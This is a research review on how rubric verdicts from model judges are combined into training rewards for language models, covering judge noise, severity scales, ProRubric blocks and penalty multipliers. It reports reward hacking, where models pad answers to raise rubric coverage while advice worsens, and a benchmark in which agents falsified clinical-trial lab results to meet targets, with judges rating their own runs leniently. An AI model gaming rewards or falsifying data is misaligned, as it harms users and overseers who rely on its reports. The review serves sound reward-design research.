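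Suppose three equally weighted requirements have gaps of 2, 2 and 8, which average 4. Response $i$ meets the first two and response $j$ meets only the third. Then $B$ is 4/3 in favor of $i$, but $G$ is −8/3, because the requirement that $j$ meets has a gap twice the average. Without noise, $j$ wins by 4/3 despite meeting fewer requirements.

With the small Mistral-7B as judge, the rewards ranked 99.00% of response pairs correctly when $G$ favored the better response, but only 86.44% when $G$ favored the worse one. The pattern held for a second dataset and a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, though the difference was as small as four percentage points in some cases.

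Rescaling the scores so that every requirement has the same gap made the rankings worse, even though the paper's test used the true labels, which no one has during training. The share of groups that Mistral-7B ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26%, and on the harder dataset Qwen3.6-27B's share fell from 36.99% to 21.95%. Rescaling removes $G$, but it divides each requirement's noise by its gap, so the requirements whose violations the judge can barely detect become the noisiest. GDPO divides each reward by its own spread and could in principle have a similar problem.

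The proposed alternative clips extreme scores. It pools all the scores in a group of responses, sorts them into a low and a high cluster, and finds the median of each. Any score below the lower median or above the upper one moves to that median. Two responses' scores on any requirement can then differ by at most the distance between the medians, before weighting. Clipping raised the share of perfectly ranked groups by 0.5 to 5.1 points over the raw scores. It had a larger effect in training. Mistral-7B scored 43.3 on WritingBench before training, 45.8 after training on raw scores, 48.5 with probabilities and 52.2 with clipping, averaged over three runs for each trained version. The training comparison did not include plain yes/no verdicts, the usual choice.

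Most of these tests define the right order by the number of requirements met, so they don't show whether clipping helps when some requirements matter more. One test used importance weights of 3 and 1 in both the reward and the reference order. Compared with equal weights, this changed the share of perfectly ranked groups by between −0.96 and +1.73 percentage points, and it hurt as often as it helped. A three-to-one ratio may therefore have very little effect on the ranking once it is multiplied by the gaps between the judge's scores.

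A large score in this system also means that the judge is confident, which is different from the fault being severe. A judge can be certain that a response contains a trivial fault but unsure whether it contains a deadly one.

### Verdicts that change when repeated

Judges can also give the same answer different scores when they grade it more than once. When Yin and colleagues had three judges grade the same 100 PRBench answers four times, GPT-6 Astra gave 76 of them the same total every time, Claude Opus 5 gave 62, and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash gave 40. When the responses in a group have nearly equal scores, this noise can determine which ones the model learns from.

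With only one verdict per response, noise in the judge's verdicts can look like a real difference between responses. Suppose a requirement is so vague that the judge passes each response with probability 0.5. About half of the responses will pass, just as they would for a clear requirement that half of them meet. POW3R gives extra weight to requirements that about half of the responses pass, so it would give extra weight to this useless one.

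Yin and colleagues collect five verdicts on each requirement for each of 16 responses. If $q$ is the probability that the judge passes a particular response, the variance of a single verdict $v$ has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(v) = \text{Var}(q) + \mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]$$

The variance in the judge's verdicts comes partly from real differences between responses and partly from the judge's inconsistency. Averaging five verdicts divides the variance from inconsistency by five and leaves the rest unchanged. A statistical model then estimates how likely it is that real differences account for at least half of the remaining variance. If that probability is below 55%, the method drops the requirement for the whole group, unless there is too little data to decide.

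The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model, in percent. The version that keeps every requirement also averages five verdicts, so extra judging doesn't explain the gain over that version.

| | HealthBench | PRBench, ordinary tasks | PRBench, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every requirement | 46.2 | 39.6 | 18.7 |
| Drop requirements at random | 43.1 | 38.9 | 12.3 |
| POW3R | 47.7 | 41.9 | 19.9 |
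| RAR² | 49.7 | 43.0 | 20.8 |

The scores came from gpt-oss-120b, which was also the judge during training, so the model might just have learned to write answers that this judge scores highly. Blind comparisons by experts make this less likely. The experts preferred the RAR² model to the one trained on every requirement on 72 of 100 HealthBench questions and 79 of 100 PRBench questions, and preferred the other model on 9 and 18, respectively. However, the method is sensitive to its threshold. With a threshold of 70% instead of 55%, it dropped a quarter of the HealthBench requirements, and the score fell to 44.6, lower than when training used every requirement.

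Yin and colleagues also report that gpt-oss-120b's agreement with experts on PRBench rose from 72.2% to 95.9% with their method. Dropping requirements can't account for the whole increase, because the method dropped only 15.1% of the items, while wrong verdicts fell from 27.8% of the items to 1.8%. Either the remaining verdicts or the experts' labels must have changed as well.

The method never drops a requirement with a weight of 8 or more, positive or negative. This sensibly keeps a statistical filter from removing essential requirements, but it also means the filter doesn't help with the requirements where a wrong verdict does the most harm. A majority vote of three independent verdicts could help by reducing a 5% false-alarm rate to 0.7%. In the earlier example, that would lower the share of flawless responses capped from 23% to under 4%.

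Voting removes only random errors, though, so a judge can still be consistently wrong. When the judge always chose its most probable next word, its verdicts became more consistent, but its agreement with experts was more than 15% lower than when it sampled its answers with high reasoning effort.

### Credit for missing content

One consistent error is giving credit for something the response never did, which *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) calls vacuous credit. In its example, a patient with a stent asks how often to go for checkups and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The response only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the requirement as met. Similarly, a judge could credit a response to the fever prompt with telling the parent to see a doctor when it only mentions that fevers in babies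 can be serious. Weights and ceilings can't correct this error because they apply only to violations the judge reports.

To measure the problem, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a requirement and had GPT-5.5 edit each one in two ways. One edit deleted everything that met the requirement, leaving the generic statements. The control edit deleted generic statements and kept the required content. The judge then graded both versions.

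| Judge | Credit kept after deleting the required content | Credit kept after deleting generic statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, removing the content a requirement asked for lowered scores by only 11 points more than removing filler. Some edits may have left traces of the required content, and both judges are small models, so a stronger judge would probably do better. But developers often choose small judges for training because they need so many verdicts.

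Their remedy is to have the judge give three scores between 0 and 1 for each requirement: whether the response satisfies it, whether the response contains the required content, and whether evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the score for that requirement. A response that only mentions the subject should therefore score low, because its content score will be low even if the judge is generous about satisfaction. A fourth score, for how well the evidence supports the response's claims as a whole, caps the total.

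Taking the lowest of the three scores penalizes correct content if any one of them is wrongly low. If each were wrongly low 5% of the time, independently of the others, about 14% of correct content would lose credit.

During training, the method also gives more weight to requirements that the model fails more often than average. Unlike POW3R's adjustments, these can't reverse the order of importance among requirements of the same type, so a frequently missed "nice-to-have" never outweighs a "must-have".

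On HealthBench-Hard, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 13.0 for accuracy with the full method and 10.6 with ordinary GRPO. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.2 points, while freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered it by 3.2. The checks seem to help less than the changes to the rubric, but each figure comes from a single training run. Dr. GRPO without any of these additions scored 13.3.

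### Rating severity

Rating severity is harder for a judge than giving a yes/no verdict. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on automated reviews of contracts and code, describes judges that badly misjudged severity. One program never released the memory it used and would crash under sustained load. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional naming, while a human expert gave it 1. Another program contained live passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it a 4 as well, noticing the code that hid the errors but praising it as defensive error handling.

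One judge, grading an AI agent's contract review, gave too much weight to a trivial error. A clause in the contract had both an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal and a stray semicolon. The agent flagged the illegal term, but the judge failed it for not flagging the semicolon.

Wahi then spent six rounds trying to bring the code judge closer to reference scores for 54 codebases. Stricter definitions didn't help, and neither did instructions to cap the score for memory leaks and similar faults. Exact agreement started at 46.3% and was 42.6% after five rounds. In the sixth, the judge had to write its reasons before its score, and agreement rose to 51.9%. This evidence is weak because the final gain over the starting point is three codebases, and a model rather than a person supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54. But it suggests that a designer should put such caps in the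 scoring formula instead of relying on the judge to apply them, though the judge must still detect the faults.

More systematic evidence comes from Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. They gave AI agents 40 office-style tasks in which breaking a rule was the easiest way to hit a target. In one, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified, and it rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25. Four judges rated each run on a scale with written definitions:

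| Severity | Definition, shortened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Did the task honestly, or refused |
| 1 | Considered an unethical strategy but decided against it |
| 2 | Was negligent, without intent |
| 3 | Gamed a measurement without altering the source data |
| 4 | Falsified source data or disabled a safety system |
| 5 | Committed systemic fraud or suppressed reports of immediate physical harm |

The judges agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Any two judges differed by 0.31 to 0.61 points on average, and they agreed on whether a run scored at least 3 in 86.5% to 95.1% of cases. No humans checked the ratings, so this agreement doesn't show that the ratings were accurate.

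On some runs, the judges disagree much more than the averages suggest. For one run of the clinical-trial task, two judges gave a 4 and the other two gave a 0. This run isn't typical. Li and colleagues list it because it was one of six, out of 318, where leaving out a judge's rating of its own behavior changed the outcome. But a developer who trained with just one of these judges would have given the run either a severe penalty or none. Three of the four judges also classed their own runs as violations less often than the other judges did, by 2.5 to 5 percentage points. That is a concern for systems like DeepSeek-V4, where the model in training is its own judge.

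The scale is better suited to rating agents' actions than to rating advice. Anything below 3 is unintentional or harmless, so an agent that carelessly endangers a patient gets a 2, while one that creates a dummy file to pass a check gets a 3. But if a model fails to tell the parent of a feverish baby to see a doctor, the risk to the baby is the same whether or not the omission was intentional. A designer who borrows a severity scale should check whether it measures intent or harm.

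The hardest distinction for model judges may be between a minor fault and no fault. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in scientific papers and used panels of three judges to grade AI-written reviews. When the judges had a list of the planted errors and only had to decide whether a review had found them, the correlation between judges was 0.90 to 0.93. It was only 0.32 to 0.58 when they had to decide whether some other criticism was a real, minor problem or a spurious one.

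### Yes/no verdicts or ratings

If severity ratings are this unreliable, a designer might prefer yes/no verdicts. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches by training two small models on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak judge (Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct) or a stronger one (gpt-oss-20b). The judges either gave a true/false verdict on each requirement or rated from 0 to 10 how well the response met it, so a lower rating meant a more severe violation.

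Ratings produced the better model in 7 of 8 comparisons with the stronger judge, but in only 3 of 8 with the weaker one. Most of the differences were small. On HealthBench, for example, the stronger judge's ratings raised one model's score from 0.261 to 0.269.

With the stronger judge, ratings matched the reference labels less well than true/false verdicts did in all four settings, although those labels came from three larger models, not from people. Ratings probably helped because they broke ties. With true/false verdicts, 26% to 38% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt had identical rewards, and ratings lowered that share in every setting. For GRPO, separating two responses can matter more than a slight loss of accuracy.

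This favors ratings for lesser requirements if the judge is capable enough. A ceiling needs a yes/no decision anyway, and Li and colleagues chose their threshold of 3 as the main measure partly because it depends less on how strictly each judge uses the scale. None of these studies tested combining yes/no verdicts for essential requirements with ratings for the rest.

When Zhang and colleagues had the judge assess the whole rubric in one call instead of one requirement per call, accuracy fell in seven of eight settings. Judging this way also created ties, and in the worst case the share of groups in which every response got the same reward rose from 2.6% to 33.8%. The weak judge became more lenient, especially towards requirements near the start and in the middle of the list. Designers tend to put essential requirements first, which is a bad place for them if the judge sees the whole list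 at once.

Zhang and colleagues, unlike Wahi, found that judges generally worked better when they gave the verdict before the explanation. This order produced the best-trained model in 12 of 16 settings. They suggest that a bad explanation can lead a weak judge to a wrong verdict if it comes first, which fits with the advantage being largest for the weak judge. The two studies' tasks also differ, since scoring an entire codebase requires more thought than checking one requirement.

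Putting the verdict first also made the judges more lenient. They recognized more of the requirements that responses met but missed more violations, and the trained models' average scores still mostly rose. An average over many requirements can improve even while the judge misses more essential failures and so doesn't apply the ceiling to those responses.

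## Training experiments that change only how verdicts are combined

Two scoring formulas may lead a model to behave differently after training, even with the same fallible judge. Testing this requires training the model twice with the same prompts, requirements and judge, changing only the formula that turns verdicts into a reward. Few studies have done this, and even the closest ones usually change something else too.

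### A weighted sum or one overall mark

Gunjal and colleagues made an early comparison of two ways to score responses with a rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts. Language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, with 7.5 requirements on average, and labeled each requirement. The explicit version turned the labels into weights: 1.0 for "essential", 0.7 for "important", 0.3 for "optional" and 0.9 for "pitfall". A pitfall requirement earns its points when the response avoids a particular mistake. In the implicit version, the judge read the labeled list and gave the whole response a single score from 1 to 10.

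With these weights, a response can make up for a serious error by meeting other requirements. One of the medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150. The rubric's seven requirements have a total weight of 5.3, so a response that gets everything right except the recommended dose scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81.

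The implicit version scored higher than the explicit one, though Gunjal and colleagues show this lead only in a chart. They also compare the implicit version with a model trained on a 1-to-10 mark without a rubric, which measures what the rubric added. The implicit version scored up to 31% higher than that model on HealthBench, and 7% higher on the multiple-choice science test GPQA-Diamond. The implicit version's lead over the explicit one is weak evidence against weighted sums, because the two versions also differ in how finely the judge can grade, and the training judge graded the HealthBench answers as well.

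In a later test on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, leaving out the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%. The increase may be due to chance, because what looks like the same setup with labels scored 35.9% in another comparison. Still, the labels produced no visible gain. Training on the essential requirements alone gave 34.9%, so the less important ones probably helped.

### Higher coverage, worse advice

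*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes much closer to isolating the effect of how verdicts are combined. It trains Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on medical prompts whose rubrics typically have 20 to 30 requirements, with three training runs for each reward. It then measures coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score, based on the detailed requirements for each conversation. Appropriateness is whether the response gets the main decision right for the user, for example whether it clearly states an emergency referral. It is scored on separate HealthBench requirements that physicians agreed on and that are not used in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judges both measures, while a different model supplies the training rewards.

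Training the 4B model on a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The 8B model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the decline came early in training; in a repeat of the 4B training, appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

The trained model answered the test prompt "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician requirements, one of which is to avoid a referral so wordy that it distracts the parent from seeking care. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had already reported a similar reversal and attributed it to failures that the rubrics didn't mention, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* mainly attributes the reversal to summing the verdicts.

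How far appropriateness fell depends heavily on the judge. In Doubao-lite's scores, it fell by only 8.2 points, while coverage rose by 17.7. Doubao-lite belongs to the same model family as the training judge. In GPT-5.6-luna's scores, appropriateness fell from 33.7 to 14.4. When judges compared medical answers blind and without a rubric, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model in 66% of the decided pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. The direction of the change is therefore fairly certain, at least according to model judges. DeepSeek agrees with physicians almost as well as they agree with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a balanced F1 scale), but the gap is wider on complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). No physicians graded the trained models' answers.

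### What the weighted sum pays for

A model can earn the same points for reminding a patient to drink water as for making the right referral, though the reminder takes no clinical judgment. The study tested which habits the reward encourages by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and rescoring them. On a 100-point scale, naming an extra checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9. Paraphrasing alone raised it by 1.1, so the effects of the needless test and the deleted advice are about as small as the noise.

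An answer that drops its main advice and mentions one more item therefore scores about six points higher. The deletion lowers the score surprisingly little, given that one requirement on a list of 25 is worth four points on average. Either the answers often implied the advice elsewhere, or the judge gave credit for deleted content, as the judges in Fan and Yoon's test often did.

### Requirements that must hold together

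The study's remedy, ProRubric, has a language model sort the whole rubric into two to five all-or-nothing blocks before training. Each block carries the combined weight of its requirements. The language model also rewrites each block as a short paragraph ending in a failure clause, which names something, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the block whatever else the response contains.

Blocks change what it pays to improve. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model meets requirement $i$, and suppose that these probabilities are independent. If requirement $i$ belongs to block $k$ with weight $w_k$, then the expected reward rises with $p_i$ at the rate

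$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{w_k}{\sum_\ell w_\ell}\ \prod_{j \neq i} p_j$$

where the product covers the other requirements in the block. Take a block with a quarter of the total weight and five equal requirements. In a weighted sum, each requirement has a rate of 0.05. In the block, the rate is 0.25 × 0.9⁴ = 0.16 if the model meets each of the other four 90% of the time, and 0.25 × 0.5⁴ = 0.016 if it meets them half the time. Completing a nearly finished block pays three times as much as before, and picking up one easy point in a neglected block pays a third as much.

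The score is still a weighted sum of the blocks. In one example, a user asks about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turns 32 requirements into four blocks, with weights of 59 for recognizing the emergency, 118 for possible causes, 36 for the expected tests and 20 for clear communication. A response that never tells the user to get urgent care can still score 174/233, or 0.75. The emergency block also fails if the response doesn't advise the user not to eat or drink, which lowers the score as much as not sending the user to a hospital.

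In the editing test, naming an item raised the score by only 2.2 points under ProRubric, down from 7.3, and adding the needless test now lowered it by 5.8. Deleting the key advice still lowered the score by only 2.2 points. Many of the original answers had probably already failed another part of the same block, so the deletion could not reduce their credit for it any further.

### What the controls rule out

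The next table gives the results for the 4B model, averaged over three training runs for each reward.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Blocks with the original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall mark for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
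| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single block | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, reweighted | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |

Grouping the requirements without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that the weighted sum had lost. One overall mark did as well as ProRubric, and slightly better for the 8B model (47.6 against 45.8). Partial credit also worked, so the benefit doesn't depend on blocks being all-or-nothing. In all the successful rewards, no requirement earns points by itself. A single block gave the same appropriateness but less coverage, probably because about two-thirds of the response groups had identical rewards, as with Tyagi and colleagues' all-or-nothing reward.

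The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of how verdicts are combined. In the block versions, the judge reads several requirements and returns one verdict for all of them, so the judge does part of the combining. A stricter test would collect a separate verdict on each requirement and apply different formulas to the same set of verdicts.

The reweighting control is the most direct test of importance weights, and it didn't improve appropriateness. It tripled the weight of the requirements tagged as critical, which were 13.5% of the total. It gave a weight of zero to formatting requirements (7.2%) and duplicates (11.3%), and −1 to requirements that encouraged needless tests (2.6%). If all the weights started equal, these changes raised the critical requirements' share of the positive weight from 13.5% to about 38%.

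Tripling the weight may have been too little. On a list of 30 requirements, one critical failure would still take only about 9% off the score. If the penalty for deleting the key advice had also tripled, from 0.9 points to 2.7, it would have stayed well below the 7.3 points for naming an extra item.

Adding one new requirement with a much larger weight did help. The fixed requirement was that the response answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, and it carried between 17% and 33% of the total weight, depending on the number of blocks. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum, from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric and from 36.7 to 44.1 with one overall mark. This addition changes the rubric as well as the weights, and the new requirement is almost the same as the physicians' requirements. It also seems to work mainly by discouraging long responses. When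 DeepSeek checked a sample of the training judge's "unmet" verdicts on the untrained model's answers, it found 52% of them unjustified.

The evidence against length as a cause is weaker than the study suggests. Halving the limit on response length made answers 42% shorter and hardly changed appropriateness, but the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as those from before training. However, when both models were limited to 2,048 tokens at test time, DeepSeek preferred ProRubric's answers to the weighted sum's in 83% of the decided medical pairs.

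A penalty for drifting from the original model also reduced the damage. With a moderate penalty, ProRubric scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, and its answers averaged 4,900 characters. The weighted sum scored 27.9 and 27.7 with the same penalty. With a penalty four times as strong, both models stayed close to where they started. ProRubric's result at the moderate setting looks like a reasonable compromise, although the study describes the penalty as restoring appropriateness only by stopping learning.

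*Rubric Dropout* (2026) changes the weighted sum by leaving out a random share of the requirements at each training step, always keeping at least three. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining requirements, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. A response whose lead depends on one easy requirement loses that lead whenever the requirement is left out. But the method drops essential requirements as often as minor ones, so in some steps failing an essential requirement doesn't lower the reward.

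### Where the result weakens

By DeepSeek's scores, none of the rewards in the table brought appropriateness back to its starting level, but Doubao-lite scored the partial-credit version at 78.7, slightly above the untrained model's 78.0. Results also differed by judge on whether ProRubric's medical answers are better overall than the untrained model's. In blind comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek picked ProRubric in 67% of the decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna picked the untrained model in 80%.

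Ordinary fine-tuning on the best of six responses to each prompt, as ranked by rubric score, improved appropriateness more than any of these rewards. The fine-tuned 4B model reached 66.3 on appropriateness, and its HealthBench score was about the same as ProRubric's. However, its accuracy fell elsewhere, including by 5.7 points on the medical exam questions in MedQA, where ProRubric lost 0.1.

To compare medicine with other domains, the study used four general requirements, such as answering the main request first and including only helpful material. The table shows the change in this score from the untrained 4B model.

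| Domain | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Performance on writing improved even with a weighted sum, and the study does not firmly explain why. In science, changing the aggregation without rewording the requirements recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, so the rewording accounted for much of ProRubric's benefit.

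The judges also disagreed on the science answers. In blind comparisons, DeepSeek preferred the weighted-sum model's answers in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 90% of the pairs it decided. DeepSeek still scored the weighted-sum model lower on the four general requirements, apparently because it gave the extra detail more weight than the length only when comparing whole answers. The science rubrics averaged only 7.5 requirements, against 27 to 32 in the other domains, so these results can't separate the effect of subject from that of rubric length.

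A weighted sum can work better when the goal is breadth. On ResearchQA, a test of answering scholarly questions, the 4B weighted-sum model scored 62.9 and ProRubric scored 61.1.

### Credit that depends on a prerequisite

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* addresses a narrower problem, in which a response fails one requirement but still earns points for another that depends on it. In one of its examples, a response must explain that a potassium level of 3.9 is normal and then conclude that low potassium is unlikely to be the main cause of the symptoms. A response that gets the first step wrong shouldn't receive full credit for the second.

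Before training, a language model reads the prompt and its rubric and marks these links. Each link has a retention factor $\lambda$, the share of the credit that survives if the prerequisite fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the first requirement decides whether the second applies at all. If $p_i$ is the judge's score for requirement $i$, its adjusted score is

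$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_j \left(\hat q_j + (1 - \hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\right)$$

where the product covers its prerequisites $j$. If the judge gives 0.1 to the potassium explanation and 0.9 to the conclusion, a strong link lowers the conclusion's score to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25.

The links also apply to penalties, which could backfire. In an example the paper gives to the graph-building model, the penalty for recommending a medicine unsafe in pregnancy applies only if the response "mentions the patient is pregnant". If that rule is taken literally, a response that recommends the medicine without mentioning the pregnancy avoids the penalty.

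The paper trains two models with GRPO on medical, writing and legal tasks, keeping the prompts, judge and original rubrics fixed. The table shows average scores across the three tasks.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates on dependent requirements | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Weighted sum, with prerequisites written into the requirements | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| Graph method | 72.6 | 73.9 |

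Rewording the requirements accounts for about half of the graph method's gain, so part of the problem lies in the rubric's text. The links also matter. On the medical task, a graph with randomly rearranged links scored 55.8, below both the weighted sum's 56.7 and the real graph's 62.9. In a blind test on 250 pairs of responses, people preferred the graph-trained model in 72.9% of the comparisons that weren't ties, but they judged how well responses fit the rubric and lacked the expertise to check the facts. The paper has no measure like appropriateness, so we don't know whether the method prevents the decline that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found.

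The gates in the second row remove only the credit for dependent requirements and leave the rest of the score unchanged, so the result is weak evidence against gates in general. These gates were also severe. When the judge found both a requirement and its prerequisite met, they kept only 19% of the requirement's credit, even though 70% of dependent requirements have just one prerequisite. Failures further up the chain presumably removed the other 81%.

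Much of the damage from the hard gates may have come from rounding each uncertain verdict to a yes or a no. Another version used the judge's probabilities instead and averaged 68.0 with Qwen, four points more than the hard gates. It was nearly as strict, since strong links kept 0.2% of the credit after a failed prerequisite and weak links kept 13%.

### Tripling the weight of one quality

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, tested weights without a model judge. They trained two models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. Software calculated 38 measures and averaged them into three scores: whether the diagram follows the notation's rules, how easy it is to read, and how closely it matches a reference diagram. The reward either weighted the three scores equally or gave one score three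 times the weight of each of the other two. The training algorithm compared four diagrams per prompt and normalized their rewards as GRPO does.

Each row of the table shows one quality's score with equal weights and with its own weight tripled. Some models were fine-tuned on example diagrams before reinforcement learning, and others were not.

| Model and quality | Fine-tuned, equal weights | Fine-tuned, tripled | Not fine-tuned, equal weights | Not fine-tuned, tripled |
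|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rules | 0.926 | 0.662 | 0.664 | 0.769 |
| Llama, readability | 0.934 | 0.813 | 0.885 | 0.929 |
| Llama, match to reference | 0.594 | 0.564 | 0.546 | 0.588 |
| Qwen, rules | 0.888 | 0.881 | 0.875 | 0.898 |
| Qwen, readability | 0.923 | 0.946 | 0.920 | 0.938 |
| Qwen, match to reference | 0.567 | 0.548 | 0.601 | 0.594 |

Rombach and colleagues recommend equal weights as the default because giving the rules more weight improved only one of the six scores in the fine-tuned models. Llama got far worse at following the rules when they counted for more.

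That advice is less convincing given the right-hand columns, where the extra weight raised five of the six scores. Each figure also comes from a single training run. As a check, Rombach and colleagues programmed the equal-weight reward in two ways that should be mathematically identical. Llama's rules score differed by 0.057 between the two versions with fine-tuning and by 0.175 without it. If identical rewards can produce gaps that large, many of the differences in the table could be due to chance.

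The scores also leave out invalid diagrams. With fine-tuned Llama, tripling the weight on matching the reference reduced valid diagrams from 102 to 38 out of 105, but the score fell only from 0.594 to 0.564.

### Ceilings and severity

No published experiment appears to compare training the same model with and without a ceiling on the whole score, or to compare importance multiplied by severity with importance alone. Developers do train with gates, but in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, for example, the gate is one part of a larger system.

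Rombach and colleagues came closest to testing a gate. They gave invalid diagrams a fixed reward of either 0 or −1, regardless of their other qualities, so the experiment compares a gate with a harsher gate. The choice made no significant difference for fine-tuned Llama. With the milder gate (a reward of 0), fine-tuned Qwen began producing nearly the same simple diagram for every description. Its rules score fell from 0.888 to 0.750, and its readability score rose from 0.923 to 0.964. Qwen's scores moved in the same directions without fine-tuning.

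With fine-tuned Qwen, the harsher gate produced 101 valid diagrams out of 105, and the milder one produced 104. Rombach and colleagues suggest that the harsher gate kept the diagrams varied, because different processes need different valid structures. Alternatively, it may have helped because, after normalization, its larger penalty weakened the push towards whichever simple diagram scored highest. Suppose three valid diagrams score 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70 and a fourth is invalid. If the invalid one gets a reward of 0, the best valid diagram's advantage is 0.31 higher than the worst valid one's. If it gets −1, the difference is only 0.13.

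ProRubric's failure clauses act as gates on single blocks. Removing them lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5, a difference smaller than ProRubric's standard deviation of 2.7 across its three runs. The test deleted only sentences that explicitly described failure, so some failure conditions may have remained in different wording.

The closest evidence on severity comes from ProRubric's partial-credit version, in which the judge scored each block from 0 to 3. Partial credit made almost no difference to appropriateness or coverage. But a single score for a whole block is a crude measure of severity, because a trivial lapse in every requirement and a complete failure of the most important one can both get a 2.

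## Training systems that treat essential failures separately

Developers of complete training systems often use a separate rule for severe failures, but they usually report only the whole system's performance. One customer-support project, however, trained several versions of its agent with different penalties.

### A multiplier for broken rules

Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, trained a 27-billion-parameter model to answer questions about a company's referral program, which pays bonuses when customers invite friends. The model looks up help articles and customer records before it answers. A reward for accuracy alone would not discourage it from stating a correct fact that breaks a rule, such as telling the invited friend how much the inviter will earn.

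The reward starts from a base score,

$$B = \min\left(1,\ p\,(0.3 + 0.7c) + 0.2\,pq\right)$$

Here $p$ is how well the material the agent retrieved supports its statements, $c$ is how much of a human operator's verified content the answer covers, and $q$ is the share of the relevant help sections that the agent found. A multiplier then lowers this score according to the severity $v$ of any violations:

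$$R = B\,\left(0.4 + 0.6\,(1 - v)\right)$$

Each broken rule adds between 0.1 and 0.5 to $v$, and failing to address the customer's need adds up to 0.15, with a maximum of 1 in total. (A further factor lowers the reward for overlong or malformed runs.)

An answer with $p = 0.9$, $c = 0.8$ and $q = 1$ that breaks no rule gets a reward of 0.95. If it also reveals the inviter's bonus, which adds 0.5 to $v$, the reward drops to 0.67. A second violation of the same weight lowers it to 0.38. The multiplier never falls below 0.4, so the model can still learn from differences between answers that break rules. Like Dr. GRPO, the training does not divide by the group's standard deviation, so the size of a penalty affects the update.

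The team built the list of violations from comments that support-quality reviewers made on 674 answers. It turned the recurring complaints into 14 yes/no checks, then kept the ten that flagged more than 5% of an earlier model's answers and flagged them clearly more often than human operators' answers. The team set the weights by hand, considering how common each violation was, how consistently it appeared when the model answered again, and how it related to human ratings of acceptability. Forbidden disclosures and broken mandatory rules got the highest weight, 0.5. The 5% threshold removes checks that rarely matter, but it would also remove a check for a dangerous mistake that happens in 1% of answers.

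The table gives results, in percent, for successive versions of the reward on 500 conversations. A judge flagged answers that contained unsupported facts or broke rules.

| Reward | Answers flagged | Customer's need addressed | Requests answered in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for broken rules | 26.7 | 60.2 | 70.0 |
| Multiplier based on one overall compliance score | 17.2 | 59.1 | 79.8 |
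| The same multiplier, with a base score that favors accuracy | 12.3 | 60.5 | 78.2 |
| Multiplier based on weighted checks | 8.1 | 70.5 | 89.3 |

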